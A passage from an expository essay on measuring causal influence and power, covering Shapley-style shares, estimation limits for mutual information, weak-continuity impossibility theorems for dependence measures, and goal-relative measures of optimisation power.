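Hiraki and colleagues prove that with four or more players, ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies five axioms. The first two are efficiency and the null player axiom. The third requires the rule to agree with the Shapley value when players interact at most in pairs, and the fourth limits the number of coalition values to 2n + 2. The fifth weakens differential marginality, which the Shapley value satisfies in full. Differential marginality requires that if the gap between two players' contributions to every coalition is the same in two games, the gap between their shares is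 the same too. ESENSC guarantees this only if the same players take part in the equal division in both games.

ESENSC gives up additivity, one of Shapley's original four axioms. Suppose three people must all turn their keys to open a safe containing $1,000, and a fourth person earns $1,000 elsewhere. If we treat these as separate games, the Shapley value and ESENSC both give each key holder $333 and the fourth person $1,000. If we combine the games, the Shapley value leaves these shares unchanged. ESENSC starts with $500 for each key holder and $1,000 for the fourth person, which is $500 too much in total, so it subtracts $125 from each person's share. The fourth person therefore loses $125 to the key holders, whose work is unrelated to theirs.

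The rule also misses contributions to coalitions of intermediate size. In the vote with weights 2, 1 and 1, it gives A everything, although A can't pass a motion without B or C. In a simple majority vote among three people, nobody can win alone and nobody's absence matters if the other two agree, so the rule has no one to give a share to and is undefined. The shares can also jump, since B's share in the weighted vote would rise from zero to about ¼ if B alone could achieve even a tiny amount.

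It may work better in practice than these examples suggest. Hiraki and colleagues tested it on models of California house prices. It came close to the exact Shapley values, often closer than standard approximations, though they could calculate the exact values only for up to 16 features. It seems suitable as a quick approximation where most interactions involve two causes, but not for votes or backup systems.

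A measure of power can also be fast to compute because it doesn't consider coalitions. In liquid democracy, members can vote directly or delegate their votes, and a delegate can pass on the votes they receive. Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues (2026), in *Power in Liquid Democracy*, measure a member's power by the number of votes they can expect to cast if each member relies on their delegate with probability p. Someone with two direct delegations has a power of 1 + 2p. Someone at the end of a chain of two has 1 + p + p², because the more distant vote arrives only if both people delegate. Grossi and colleagues show that a set of natural axioms uniquely determines this measure, and that PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, can compute it efficiently. Earlier measures for liquid democracy adapted the Banzhaf index and were intractable. Unlike them, the new measure doesn't reflect whether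 a member's votes decide the outcome. It gives 51 to someone who always casts 51 of 100 votes, even though that person decides every majority vote.

### Estimates from samples

Without a model, we have to estimate influence from data. The easiest case is mutual information between variables with few values, where we can count how often each combination occurs and put the frequencies into the formula. Even this estimate is too high on average. According to *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026), the error is about

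(K₁ − 1)(K₂ − 1) / 2n

in natural units (nats, each worth 1.44 bits), where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of values and n is the sample size. Two independent variables with ten values each will therefore appear to share about 0.06 bits in a sample of 1,000. A measure that is exactly zero without influence will rarely have an estimate of zero.

To estimate causal strength, Janzing and colleagues simulate the cut. They fit structural equations to the data, which also gives the noise in each observation, and split the sample in half. In one half they shuffle the values of X among the observations and recalculate Y with the original noise. They then compare this altered half with the untouched one:

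estimate of D(P||Q) = (n/k) Σ log( d′ᵢ / dᵢ ) + log( k/(k − 1) )

Here n is the number of variables and k is the number of observations in each half. For each untouched observation i, dᵢ is the distance to a near neighbour in its own half and d′ᵢ is the distance to the corresponding neighbour in the altered half. If the cut changes little, these distances are similar and the logarithms are near zero. Because causal strength is additive over targets, we can also estimate each target's term separately, which takes less data.

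Janzing and colleagues tried this on simulated linear systems with normally distributed noise. For a graph with a single arrow, some of the estimates from 1,000 samples had a significant bias, and those from 2,000 were more reliable. They then generated 100 random sets of coefficients for graphs with an arrow between every two variables. With 1,000 samples, the estimates were not noticeably worse for six variables (five, according to a figure caption) than for three. The results are encouraging, but the method had the advantage that the systems were linear.

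The estimates were inaccurate when the noise was very small. In another simulation, two time series, X and Y, each copied the other's last value with noise of size 2⁻ᵐ, relative to the variation in the series. The strength of X's influence on Y is then exactly m bits. In series of 5,000 and 50,000 steps, Janzing and colleagues report large errors once m reached about 6. The pairs of cause and effect lie almost on a line, but the cut scatters them across a plane, so hardly any altered observations fall near the original ones.

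### Limits on large amounts of information

Difficulty with strong influences is not peculiar to that estimator. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that reports a lower bound on mutual information and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the true distribution. They prove that for N ≥ 50 samples, with a probability of at least 96%,

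reported bound ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

| Samples | Highest bound |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 47 bits |
| 9 × 10¹³ | 100 bits |

If an agent controls 100 lights through 100 switches, and each switch is up half the time independently of the others, the true value is 100 bits, but without further assumptions a million observations are not enough to certify even half of that.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. If we draw 1,000 numbered balls from a box, putting each one back, and never see a repeat, the box may contain a hundred million numbers or vastly more. A method that must be right in both cases can report only the smaller amount of information. The largest box size we can rule out grows with the square of the number of draws, and the information grows with the logarithm of the box size.

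Assumptions can remove this limit. If we know that the 100 switches and their lights are separate systems, we can estimate 1 bit for each from a modest sample and add the results. Additivity therefore helps with estimation as well as interpretation, but the data can't fully verify that the systems are separate. We can also give up the guarantee, as McAllester and Stratos propose, by estimating two entropies and subtracting. This produces realistic values for large mutual information, but the estimate could be too high or too low.

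Later work has not removed the difficulty. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested several kinds of estimator and found "no universal winner". All of them underestimated mutual information when its true value was high. They also give an additional reason for the difficulty, which applies even when the formula is simple. For two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). When ρ is 0.999999, this is 9.5 bits, but the formula magnifies a small error in ρ about 700,000 times.

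Their tests also show that invariance can fail in estimation even when it holds in theory. One estimator, based on the same kind of neural network that generates images, gave about 144 bits for normally distributed variables when the true value was 185. When each variable was rescaled to be uniformly distributed, the estimate fell to about 72 bits, although the true value was still 185.

Estimates can also be too high. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) describes neural networks trained on pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits of information. On the training data, the estimates kept rising as the networks fitted finer details, and one method substantially overshot the true value. On new data, the estimates rose at first and then collapsed. Anyone who uses such estimates should therefore check them on data the network has not seen.

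### Combinations that never occur

More samples don't help if the data lack the combinations that a measure depends on. Because cutting a wire feeds in random values of X, the strength of the arrow from switch X to the hallway light depends on P(y|x,z) for every combination of a value that X takes and a value that Z takes, including combinations that never occur together. If the switches always match and the light is always off, at least three wirings fit the data:

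| Wiring | X up, Z down | X down, Z up | Strength of X → light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither switch works | off | off | 0 bits |
| On only with X up and Z down | on | off | ½ bit |
| On when the switches differ | on | on | 1 bit |

The strengths assume that each switch is up half the time. An infinite sample would not tell us which wiring is right. The average causal effect has the same problem, since we don't know what effect X would have while Z stays fixed. Conditional mutual information can be computed from only the combinations that occur, but it is zero for all three wirings.

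An experiment that sets the switches to different positions would resolve this. Without one, we can assume a form for the mechanism, as Janzing and colleagues do when they fit linear equations, but the result then depends on the assumption. Even with independent switches and unlimited data, a linear regression of the light on the two switches gives coefficients of zero, so the estimated influence would be zero instead of one bit.

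A more cautious approach is to report the range of values that fit the data, here 0 to 1 bit. Under postulate P3, conditional mutual information is a lower bound on causal strength, so we can sometimes establish that an influence is strong without knowing its exact strength.

Cases where the switches differ can also come from accidents or from data collected elsewhere. A sample of 1,000 contains about 100 such cases if the switches differ one time in ten, but most likely none if they differ one time in 10,000. Another hallway with the same wiring may have switches that move independently, and its records would show how the light responds. Because of locality, we could combine that response with the first hallway's frequencies to calculate the strength of its arrow without touching a switch.

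## Robustness to a wrong model

Even unlimited data give the wrong answer if we interpret them with the wrong causal model. The model's graph may omit a common cause or have an arrow pointing the wrong way, or the graph may be right but the probabilities slightly off. More data of the same kind will correct the probabilities but not the graph.

### Errors in the causal graph

Take the two coins that match nine times in ten. Suppose there is also a hidden fair coin U, and the first person always lays X the same way up as U. The second person looks at U in a fraction h of the rounds and at X in the rest, and copies what they see with a 10% error rate. X and U always match, so the data are identical for every h. If we set X by hand, however, it no longer follows U, and Y matches X with probability

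0.9 (1 − h) + 0.5 h

| Rounds in which Y copies U | Average causal effect | Information flow | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| A quarter | 0.60 | 0.278 bits | 0.326 bits |
| Half | 0.40 | 0.119 bits | 0.168 bits |
| All | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Anyone who doesn't know about U will report the top row in every case. A reversed arrow is just as hard to notice. If the second person sets Y by a fair coin toss and the first copies it as X with a 10% error rate, the data are the same again, but X has no influence on Y.

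The problem also occurs with time series. If a hidden source sends each of its random bits to X after one step and to Y after two, the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, although X has no effect on Y.

One response is to calculate bounds, a method that the economist Charles Manski developed. Suppose we assume nothing about hidden causes and ask how often Y would show heads if we always set X to heads. In half the rounds X shows heads anyway, so our intervention changes nothing, and these rounds include the 45% of all rounds in which both coins show heads. In the other half we have no idea what Y would have done. The answer is therefore between 0.45 and 0.95. If we always set X to tails, it is between 0.05 and 0.55. The average causal effect is the difference, so it lies between −0.10 and 0.90. For any two variables with values 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives

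−P(X ≠ Y) ≤ ACE(X→Y) ≤ P(X = Y)

This interval always has a width of 1 and always contains zero, so observation can never prove an effect without a further assumption. For the coins, the information flow could be anything from 0 to 0.714 bits. The lower bound on causal strength from postulate P3 doesn't help, because we would have to condition on U.

Sensitivity analysis instead measures how wrong the graph would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Y shows heads nine times as often when X shows heads as when X shows tails. If X has no effect on Y and a hidden binary factor explains the whole difference, that factor must be at least nine times as common when X shows heads. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues applied this argument to smoking. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers, so a hidden trait that explained the difference would have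 to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody knew of such a trait. The argument makes it very hard to believe that smoking has no effect, though it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

### Weak continuity

Now suppose that the graph is right and the probabilities are slightly wrong. We would like the measured influence to be only slightly wrong too. To make this precise, we say that a sequence of pairs (Xₙ, Yₙ) converges weakly to (X, Y) if

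E g(Xₙ, Yₙ) → E g(X, Y) for every bounded continuous function g

A measure μ is weakly continuous if μ(Xₙ, Yₙ) → μ(X, Y) whenever (Xₙ, Yₙ) converges in distribution to (X, Y). Roughly, this convergence means that for any grid over the possible values, however fine, the probability of each cell under (Xₙ, Yₙ) approaches its probability under (X, Y).

Arató, Katona and colleagues (2021), in *Rényi 100, quantitative and qualitative (in)dependence*, argue that we can't base conclusions on a measure that a minor perturbation could move from 1 to 0. Bücher and Dette (2024), in *On the lack of weak continuity of Chatterjee's correlation coefficient*, add that statistics depends on weak convergence, because a sample's distribution converges weakly to the true one as the sample grows.

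Mutual information is continuous in this sense if X and Y have finitely many values, but causal strength may not be, because it can depend heavily on combinations of values that almost never occur. Suppose the two hallway switches differ one time in a million. The light's behavior at those moments hardly affects the probability of anything we might observe, but it determines whether the arrow from switch X has a strength of 1 bit or zero.

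### The conflict with invariance

Mutual information also fails with continuous variables, as does every other measure that is invariant under all relabellings. Let X be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let Y be X with its first k decimal digits swapped with the next k. If k = 2, for example, X = 0.271828… gives Y = 0.182728….

X and Y determine each other. But the first k digits of X are independent of the first k digits of Y, because the first k digits of Y come from further along in X. As k grows, the pair therefore converges weakly to two independent variables.

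This example is enough to prove two impossibility results. Arató and colleagues state the following theorem, which two of them had proved earlier. Suppose a measure of dependence applies to all bounded variables that aren't constant, and is zero exactly when the variables are independent. If it is invariant under every one-to-one transformation, it can't be weakly continuous. The proof takes three steps:

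1. Swapping digits is a one-to-one transformation of X, so by invariance μ(X, Y) = μ(X, X) for every k.
2. If μ were weakly continuous, μ(X, Y) would approach its value for independent variables, which is zero.
3. Then μ(X, X) would be zero, although X is certainly not independent of itself.

Bücher and Dette show, without assuming invariance, that no measure is weakly continuous if it is 0 exactly when X and Y are independent and 1 exactly when Y is a function of X. In the example, such a measure is 1 for every k but 0 for the independent pair in the limit. They credit Mikusinski, Sherwood and Taylor with the same observation in 1992.

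Arató and colleagues point out that no measure of dependence can satisfy all seven of Rényi's postulates and also be weakly continuous. The maximal correlation, for example, satisfies all seven, as Rényi showed, but isn't weakly continuous. In a sample where no value repeats, we can always relabel the values of X to match those of Y, so the maximal correlation in the sample is 1 even if the variables are independent.

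The digit swap is one example of a general construction. We spread probability evenly along the diagonal of a square, cut the square into vertical strips and shuffle them, perhaps flipping some. Y is then a function of X. Mathematicians proved in 1978 and 1992 that such shuffles can approximate any joint distribution of two uniform variables as closely as we like. So at any given resolution, even a noisy relationship between two variables looks the same as some deterministic one.

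Bücher and Dette's main target is a coefficient that the statistician Sourav Chatterjee made popular in 2021:

ξ = ∫ Var( P(Y ≥ y | X) ) dP(y) / ∫ Var( 1{Y ≥ y} ) dP(y)

Here 1{Y ≥ y} is 1 if Y reaches the threshold y and 0 otherwise. The numerator measures how much X changes the probability of reaching each threshold, and the denominator is the most that X could change it. The coefficient is 0 only if X and Y are independent and 1 only if Y is a function of X.

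Continuity fails so badly that pairs arbitrarily close to independent can have any value of ξ between 0 and 1. If we draw from the digit-swap pair with probability α and from an independent pair otherwise, then ξ = α² for every k, although the mixture becomes indistinguishable from an independent pair as k grows. A half-and-half mixture, for example, has ξ = ¼. Bücher and Dette prove more generally that, for any pair of continuous variables and any value from its own ξ up to 1, there are pairs arbitrarily close to it with that value.

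### Influence on the distant future

The same conflict arises in a simple dynamical system, the doubling map. Start with a number X between 0 and 1, double it at each step and drop the whole part. After t steps the state is

Yₜ = fractional part of 2ᵗX

In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left. X determines Yₜ exactly for every t. But Yₜ begins at digit t + 1 of X, so if X is uniformly distributed, its first t digits provide no information about Yₜ.

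Distance correlation, which depends on how far apart observations are, is exactly 2⁻ᵗ for this system. The table compares it with Chatterjee's coefficient and with the information that the first ten binary digits of X alone give about Yₜ.

| Steps | Chatterjee's coefficient | Information from ten digits of X | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 bits | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 bits | 0.5 |
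| 5 | 1 | 5 bits | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 bits | 0.001 |

Under the interventionist definition, the initial state influences the distant future. Changing only digit t + 1 of X moves Yₜ by ½, and any such difference counts as influence under the sharp null criterion. The mutual information between X and Yₜ is infinite at every step.

But suppose someone can choose only the first ten digits, and chance settles the rest. The channel capacity from their choice to the state after t steps is 10 − t bits until it reaches zero at ten steps. From then on, the distribution of the state is the same whatever they chose. They still affect what happens, because a different choice would usually come with different later digits or at least a different path, but they have no control over the distant state.

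If the question is about control, it makes sense to include the intervention's limited precision in the model. The answer is then finite and declines as the system runs. If the question is whether the future would have been different, we shouldn't require weak continuity, because any weakly continuous measure must approach zero here. In neither case should we take the infinite mutual information as evidence of enormous power over the future.

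### Tests and confidence intervals

The lack of continuity also limits what we can learn from data. In a sample with no repeated values of X, Y is always a function of X, so putting the sample's own distribution into the formula for Chatterjee's coefficient gives 1, whatever its true value. Chatterjee's estimator avoids this by comparing the Y values of observations whose X values are close together.

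A better estimator can't remove every difficulty. The easiest case should be testing whether ξ is 0 or 1 when we know it is one of the two. Bücher and Dette show that for any test whose statistic varies continuously with the data, and for every sample size, there is a pair with ξ = 1 that the test detects hardly more often than it raises a false alarm. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the test would miss that perfect dependence almost 95% of the time. The digit-swap example produces such a pair when k is large enough for the sample to look independent.

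Confidence intervals are no better. If a 95% interval is valid for every pair of continuous variables and its ends vary continuously with the data, then in at least 90% of samples it must contain every value from the true ξ up to 1. If the variables are independent, it must cover the whole scale in those samples, even with a billion observations. If we know that ξ is at most 0.8, the interval must still extend from the true value to 0.8.

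Bücher and Dette stress that this applies only to guarantees that hold for all distributions at once. For a fixed distribution, an interval may well become short and accurate as the sample grows, but we can't say in advance how large the sample must be.

In some measures the jumps go only one way. Wang shows this for the coverage correlation, which compares the joint distribution of two variables with the one they would have if they were independent. For continuous variables it is 1 whenever Y is a function of X, so it can't be weakly continuous. But if (Xₙ, Yₙ) converges weakly to (X, Y), its values satisfy

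lim inf κ(Xₙ, Yₙ) ≥ κ(X, Y)

So if a model gives a value of 0.6 and is close enough to the truth, the true value can't be far below 0.6, though it may be far above. Such a measure can help establish that a dependence is strong, but not that it is weak.

### Weaker invariance

Giving up most of the invariance is one way to recover continuity. Arató and colleagues propose four axioms for a measure of dependence:

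- It is zero exactly when the variables are independent.
- It doesn't change under shifts, rotations, reflections or a change of units.
- It is 1 exactly when such a transformation turns X into Y.
- It is weakly continuous, provided that the average squares of the variables stay bounded.

Distance correlation satisfies all four. To define it, take independent copies (X′, Y′) and (X″, Y″) of the pair and calculate

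dCov²(X, Y) = E|X−X′||Y−Y′| + E|X−X′| E|Y−Y′| − 2E|X−X′||Y−Y″|

Distance correlation is dCov(X, Y) divided by the square root of dCov(X, X) dCov(Y, Y). Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2008) explain that the squared distance covariance is also a weighted sum of departures from independence. If the weights have a finite total, the measure changes with the units and can come arbitrarily close to zero for dependent variables. Their weights have an infinite total, so the measure does not depend on the units and is never zero for dependent variables.

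For two numerical variables, distance correlation is 1 only if their values lie on a straight line, so it is below 1 for Y = X³, even though X determines Y completely. It is also symmetric in X and Y, so to measure the influence of X on Y we would have to apply it to data from an experiment that sets X.

Even invariance under changes of units can conflict with weak continuity. Suppose a cause consists of two independent measurements, and the second one determines Y. If we express only the second in ever larger units, its values shrink towards zero, and the pair converges weakly to one that provides no information about Y. A measure that is invariant to the units of each measurement would stay the same, while a weakly continuous measure that is zero for independent variables must approach zero. Distance correlation avoids the conflict because it is invariant to a change of units only when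 every component of a variable is rescaled by the same factor.

Transport distances are another option. Arató and colleagues describe the "earth mover's correlation", which treats the joint distribution as a pile of earth and calculates the work needed to move it into the shape it would have under independence. It is weakly continuous and zero only for independent variables. If we swap the first three digits of X with the next three, no earth has to move further than 0.002, and the correlation is at most 0.006. But it is much slower to calculate than distance correlation.

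Using distance does not by itself make a measure robust, however. The Wasserstein correlations in *On a copula product characterizing independence and perfect functional dependence* (Ansari, 2026) also use transport costs, but they compare the distribution of Y at each exact value of X with the overall distribution of Y. After a digit swap, each exact value of X leaves only one possible value of Y, so the measure is 1. Ansari therefore looks for additional conditions under which such measures are continuous.

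### Assumptions about the mechanism

If the mechanism is smooth enough, we can keep Chatterjee's coefficient, ξ. Ansari and Fuchs (2026), in *On continuity of Chatterjee's rank correlation and related dependence measures*, imagine running the mechanism twice with the same X but fresh noise to get two outcomes, Y and Y′. These are independent exactly when X and Y are, and equal exactly when Y is a function of X. For continuous outcomes, ξ depends only on the joint distribution of Y and Y′, and it converges whenever that distribution converges weakly.

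To guarantee this, they require that (Xₙ, Yₙ) converge weakly and that a small change in X have only a small effect on the distribution of Y, uniformly over all later models in the sequence. Digit swaps and the doubling map violate the second requirement, because ever smaller changes in X move Y across much of its range.

Many ordinary models meet it. If Y = f(X) + ε, the noise ε is independent of X and f(X) has a continuous distribution, then ξ changes continuously with the distribution of the noise. Ansari and Fuchs also show that leaving out a small term does little harm. If the true mechanism is

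Y = f(X) + γ g(X) + ε

and γ is close to zero, a model without the term γ g(X) gives nearly the right value. A researcher with good reason to believe in such a mechanism has little to fear from shuffles. But the data can't fully confirm that belief, since a smooth, noisy relationship and a sufficiently fine shuffle look the same.

### Stability of Shapley shares

Shares of influence can be stable without any assumption that the mechanism is smooth. Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz (2026), in *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks*, study how people's choices depend on messages from those around them. They consider an outcome Y that is a function of independent inputs Z₁, Z₂ and so on, and has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The value of a set S of inputs is the variance in Y that it explains:

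v(S) = Var( E[Y | Z_S] )

The Shapley values of this game are never negative and sum to 1. If Y and Y′ are two outcomes that depend on the same inputs, with shares φ and φ′, then

½ Σ |φᵢ − φ′ᵢ| ≤ √( E[(Y − Y′)²] )

Suppose our model has a lamp that always follows a fair switch, but in reality an independent fault reverses the lamp one time in a hundred. If we count "on" as 1 and "off" as −1, the squared difference between the modeled and actual outcomes is 4 when the fault occurs and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.04. The bound guarantees that no group's total share is wrong by more than √0.04 = 0.2. The actual error is about 0.02, because the fault's correct share is about 2% and the model assigns all the credit to the switch.

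Hutchcroft and colleagues note that classical Shapley values don't have this stability in general. Their result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because it requires the two outcomes to be close on the same inputs, which is much stronger than having similar distributions at finite resolution. It also assumes that the inputs are independent, so it doesn't apply when they have a hidden common cause.

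## Measuring influence relative to a goal

Even with the right model, a measure like causal strength can't distinguish a cleaner from a burglar, because both may change a flat by the same number of bits. To tell them apart, we have to specify a goal and measure how far an action moves the world towards it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses both kinds of measure. It defines an AI adviser's power by how far its advice can move a person's future states and actions from their default course, in any direction. It defines the person's own power separately for each utility function, which scores outcomes by how desirable they are.

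### Optimisation power

In 2008, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal-relative measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*. We count the outcomes at least as desirable as the one achieved, divide by the number of possible outcomes, and take the negative logarithm. Achieving the second best of eight outcomes therefore takes −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits of optimisation power.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, generalise this with three ingredients. The default distribution p gives the probability of each outcome if we don't act, the action distribution q gives the probabilities if we do, and u is a utility function. The optimisation power of an outcome x is then

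OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), over every outcome y with u(y) ≥ u(x)

This measures how unlikely such a good result would be by default. The score of an action is the average of OP(x) under q.

Suppose three envelopes contain $0, $3 and $4, and utility is equal to dollars. By default, someone picks an envelope at random. Ann always takes the $3, and Ben tosses a coin to choose between the $0 and the $4. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use these numbers as a counterexample to Yudkowsky's measure:

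| Action | Average utility | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick (default) | 2.33 | 0.723 bits |
| Ann takes $3 | 3 | 0.585 bits |
| Ben tosses a coin | 2 | 0.792 bits |

Ann does better than Ben on average but gets a lower score. She even scores less than someone who does nothing, while Ben scores more by making things worse.

This happens because the measure uses only the order of the outcomes. If the middle envelope contained $1, Ben's gamble would be better than Ann's choice, but the order of the envelopes and both scores would stay the same. No measure that ignores the sizes of the utilities can rank Ann and Ben correctly in both cases. For cases where we know the utility function, Yudkowsky suggests measuring how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. This measure never ranks a worse plan above a better one, but we would have to decide how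 to weight the possible plans.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel first tried replacing probabilities with shares of the expected utility above that of the worst outcome. The $4 envelope provides 4/7 of the default expected utility, so taking it scores −log₂(4/7) = 0.807 bits. They rejected this measure because an impossible but terrible outcome changes the score. (They write that such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily low. In fact, as it gets worse, the score approaches Yudkowsky's, which is 1.585 bits here.)

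### Six desiderata

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then stated what they wanted from a measure OP(p, q, u), where r is the distribution produced by another action:

- Continuity: OP is continuous in p, q and u.
- Invariance under positive scaling: OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for every α > 0.
- Invariance under translation: OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) for every β.
- Zero for unchanged expected utility: OP(p, q, u) = 0 whenever E_q(u) = E_p(u).
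- Strict monotonicity: OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) whenever E_q(u) > E_r(u).
- Convex-linearity: OP(p, λq + (1−λ)r, u) = λ OP(p, q, u) + (1−λ) OP(p, r, u) for every λ from 0 to 1.

The two invariance requirements are needed because a utility function has no natural unit or zero. Doubling every utility, or adding 100 to each, leaves someone's choices between gambles unchanged. In this setting, Alex Altair's 2012 proposal in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* amounts to dividing the gain in expected utility by the size of the default expected utility, so the result depends on where zero is set. A rise from 1 to 2 counts as 100%, but if we add 9 to every utility, the same rise counts as 10%. Altair recognised that the proposal needs an intrinsic zero, and speculated that one might exist because every optimiser needs certain conditions and resources to exist.

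Convex-linearity makes an action's score the average of the scores for single outcomes, just as entropy is the average information in single events. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel add a seventh, informal desideratum, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". It should be more informative than expected utility, and impossible outcomes shouldn't affect it.

Their Proposition 1 is that the six formal desiderata leave only an expected utility, in some choice of unit and zero. We can write the result as

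OP(p, q, u) = ( E_q(u) − E_p(u) ) / s(p, u)

where s is a positive, continuous unit of measurement that doubles when we double u and stays the same when we add a constant to u. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Let f(x) be the score of an action that produces x for certain. By convex-linearity, the score of any action is the average of f under its distribution.
2. By strict monotonicity, the average of f ranks actions in the same order as the average of u. According to a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two utility functions that rank all gambles alike differ only in unit and zero, so f = αu + β with α > 0.
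3. The default leaves expected utility unchanged, so its score is zero and β = −αE_p(u).
4. By the two invariance requirements, α must halve when u doubles and ignore any constant added to u. The unit s is 1/α.

For example, we could use the difference between the best and worst utilities as the unit. Ann then scores (3 − 2.33)/4 = 0.17 and Ben scores −0.08. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel instead suggest u(x₁) − u(x₂) for two fixed outcomes, but this difference is negative for anyone who prefers x₂, so dividing by it would reverse that person's ranking of actions.

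They consider the result moderately strong evidence that the six desiderata rule out anything interesting, although a subtler unit might still be useful. Such a unit would also have trouble being "not weird". If the unit is the range, adding an impossible envelope that costs its owner $1,000 divides Ann's score by 251. The standard deviation of utility under the default is unaffected by impossible outcomes, but it is zero if the default outcome is certain.

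No other unit can solve this problem when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose the default always leaves us with nothing, and the possible prizes are a book and a bicycle. If an action always wins the book, the bicycle is impossible, so the bicycle's utility can't affect the unit. By the same argument with the prizes swapped, the book's utility can't affect it either. Yet if getting nothing has a utility of zero, doubling the utilities of both prizes doubles u, which must double the unit.

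### A goal that makes no difference

There is also a difficulty in the definitions themselves, because they allow u to be constant, as it is for someone who doesn't care what happens. Take any p, q and u, and shrink the utilities by multiplying them by a number ε that approaches zero. Then

OP(p, q, u) = OP(p, q, εu) → OP(p, q, 0) = 0

The first equality follows from invariance under positive scaling, and the limit follows from continuity. The last value is zero because no action changes the expected value of a constant utility. So OP is zero for every action and every utility function, which contradicts strict monotonicity whenever one action is better than another.

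So no measure satisfies even these four desiderata as literally stated. Proposition 1 remains true, but only because no unit s meets its conditions either. We can fix this by excluding constant utility functions, and the range then provides a measure that satisfies all six desiderata. The exclusion loses little, since someone indifferent between all outcomes has no goal to advance.

The derivation also shows that a scale-invariant measure does not reflect how much is at stake. Someone who barely cares which envelope they get receives the same score as someone whose life depends on it, as long as their utilities are in the same proportions.

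### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, another AI safety researcher, suggested dropping convex-linearity. His idea is to begin with a goal-neutral measure of disturbance, such as KL divergence, and ask how little disturbance would have been enough to do as well:

OP⁺(p, q, u) = min D(p||r), over every distribution r with E_r(u) ≥ E_q(u)

Ann's choice raises the average from $2.33 to $3. The smallest disturbance that does this gives the $0, $3 and $4 envelopes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The divergence from the default to these probabilities is only 0.138 bits, while the divergence to Ann's choice is infinite because she rules out two envelopes that the default allows. Most of her change was therefore unnecessary for the goal.

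OP⁺ is zero for any action that lowers expected utility. For these actions, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel define a negative score, minus the least disturbance needed to get back to a result as good as the default:

OP⁻(p, q, u) = min D(q||r), over every distribution r with E_r(u) ≥ E_p(u)

The full measure is OP⁺ − OP⁻, which gives Ben −0.020 bits.

The measure violates convex-linearity. Suppose a machine works half the time and a technician can raise this to 90%. The technician's visit scores 0.737 bits. If a coin toss decides whether the technician comes, the machine works 70% of the time. Convex-linearity would require half the score, 0.37 bits, but the measure gives 0.126 bits. We can therefore score actions, but not by averaging over outcomes.

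MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel claim that the measure satisfies the other five desiderata. Besides the problem with constant utilities, this claim is wrong for harmful actions. Suppose the default is worth $3.50 on average, with the same three amounts possible. An action that always yields $3 scores −1 bit. Another action yields $4 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, so it is worth $2.80 on average, but it scores −0.15 bits. The worse action gets the better score because OP⁻ depends on the whole distribution q. We can fix this by using the least disturbance of the default that would do at least as badly, since this quantity depends on q only through its expected utility.

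Another oddity is that anyone who always takes the $4 scores infinity, because the default never makes the best outcome certain. If we reverse the arguments of the divergence and minimise D(r||p), the score is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's. This change seems reasonable, since Garrabrant's idea doesn't depend on a particular measure of disturbance.

### Difficulty and desirability

A commenter objected to the idea that a better result should always count as more optimisation, arguing that optimisation power should measure how hard a result is to achieve rather than how desirable it is. Suppose someone who wants money can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. The idea implies that the robbery requires less optimisation power, and the commenter questioned why it should.

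The proposal's defenders replied that this view is very reasonable, but that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation. They argued that a robber who neither enjoys robbery nor profits much from it hasn't done anything impressive by their own standards. They added that how desirable people's achievements are can indicate how many options they had, but how difficult those achievements are can't, because people don't aim for difficulty.

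The reply seems right for a measure of success, but we can learn little about ability from such a measure. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but Yudkowsky's measure assigns far more bits to pressing the first. The same reader pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A default distribution can reflect this difference, but then most of the work in defining the measure is choosing that distribution.

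Yudkowsky also distinguishes optimisation power from effort. A task that is hard for one mind may be trivial for another. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue made their effort once, but the machine has to search for good moves in every game.

Some researchers have formalised related ideas without measuring success. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats an optimiser's power as an input, k. The optimiser takes k, a goal and an initial distribution, and returns a new distribution. When k is zero, the distribution stays the same, and as k grows, it becomes more concentrated on high-value states. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which MacDermott co-authored, measures how much better a utility function predicts an agent's behaviour than chance does. This shows whether the agent acts as if it had the goal, but not how far it moves the world towards that goal.

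### Influence when other actions are possible

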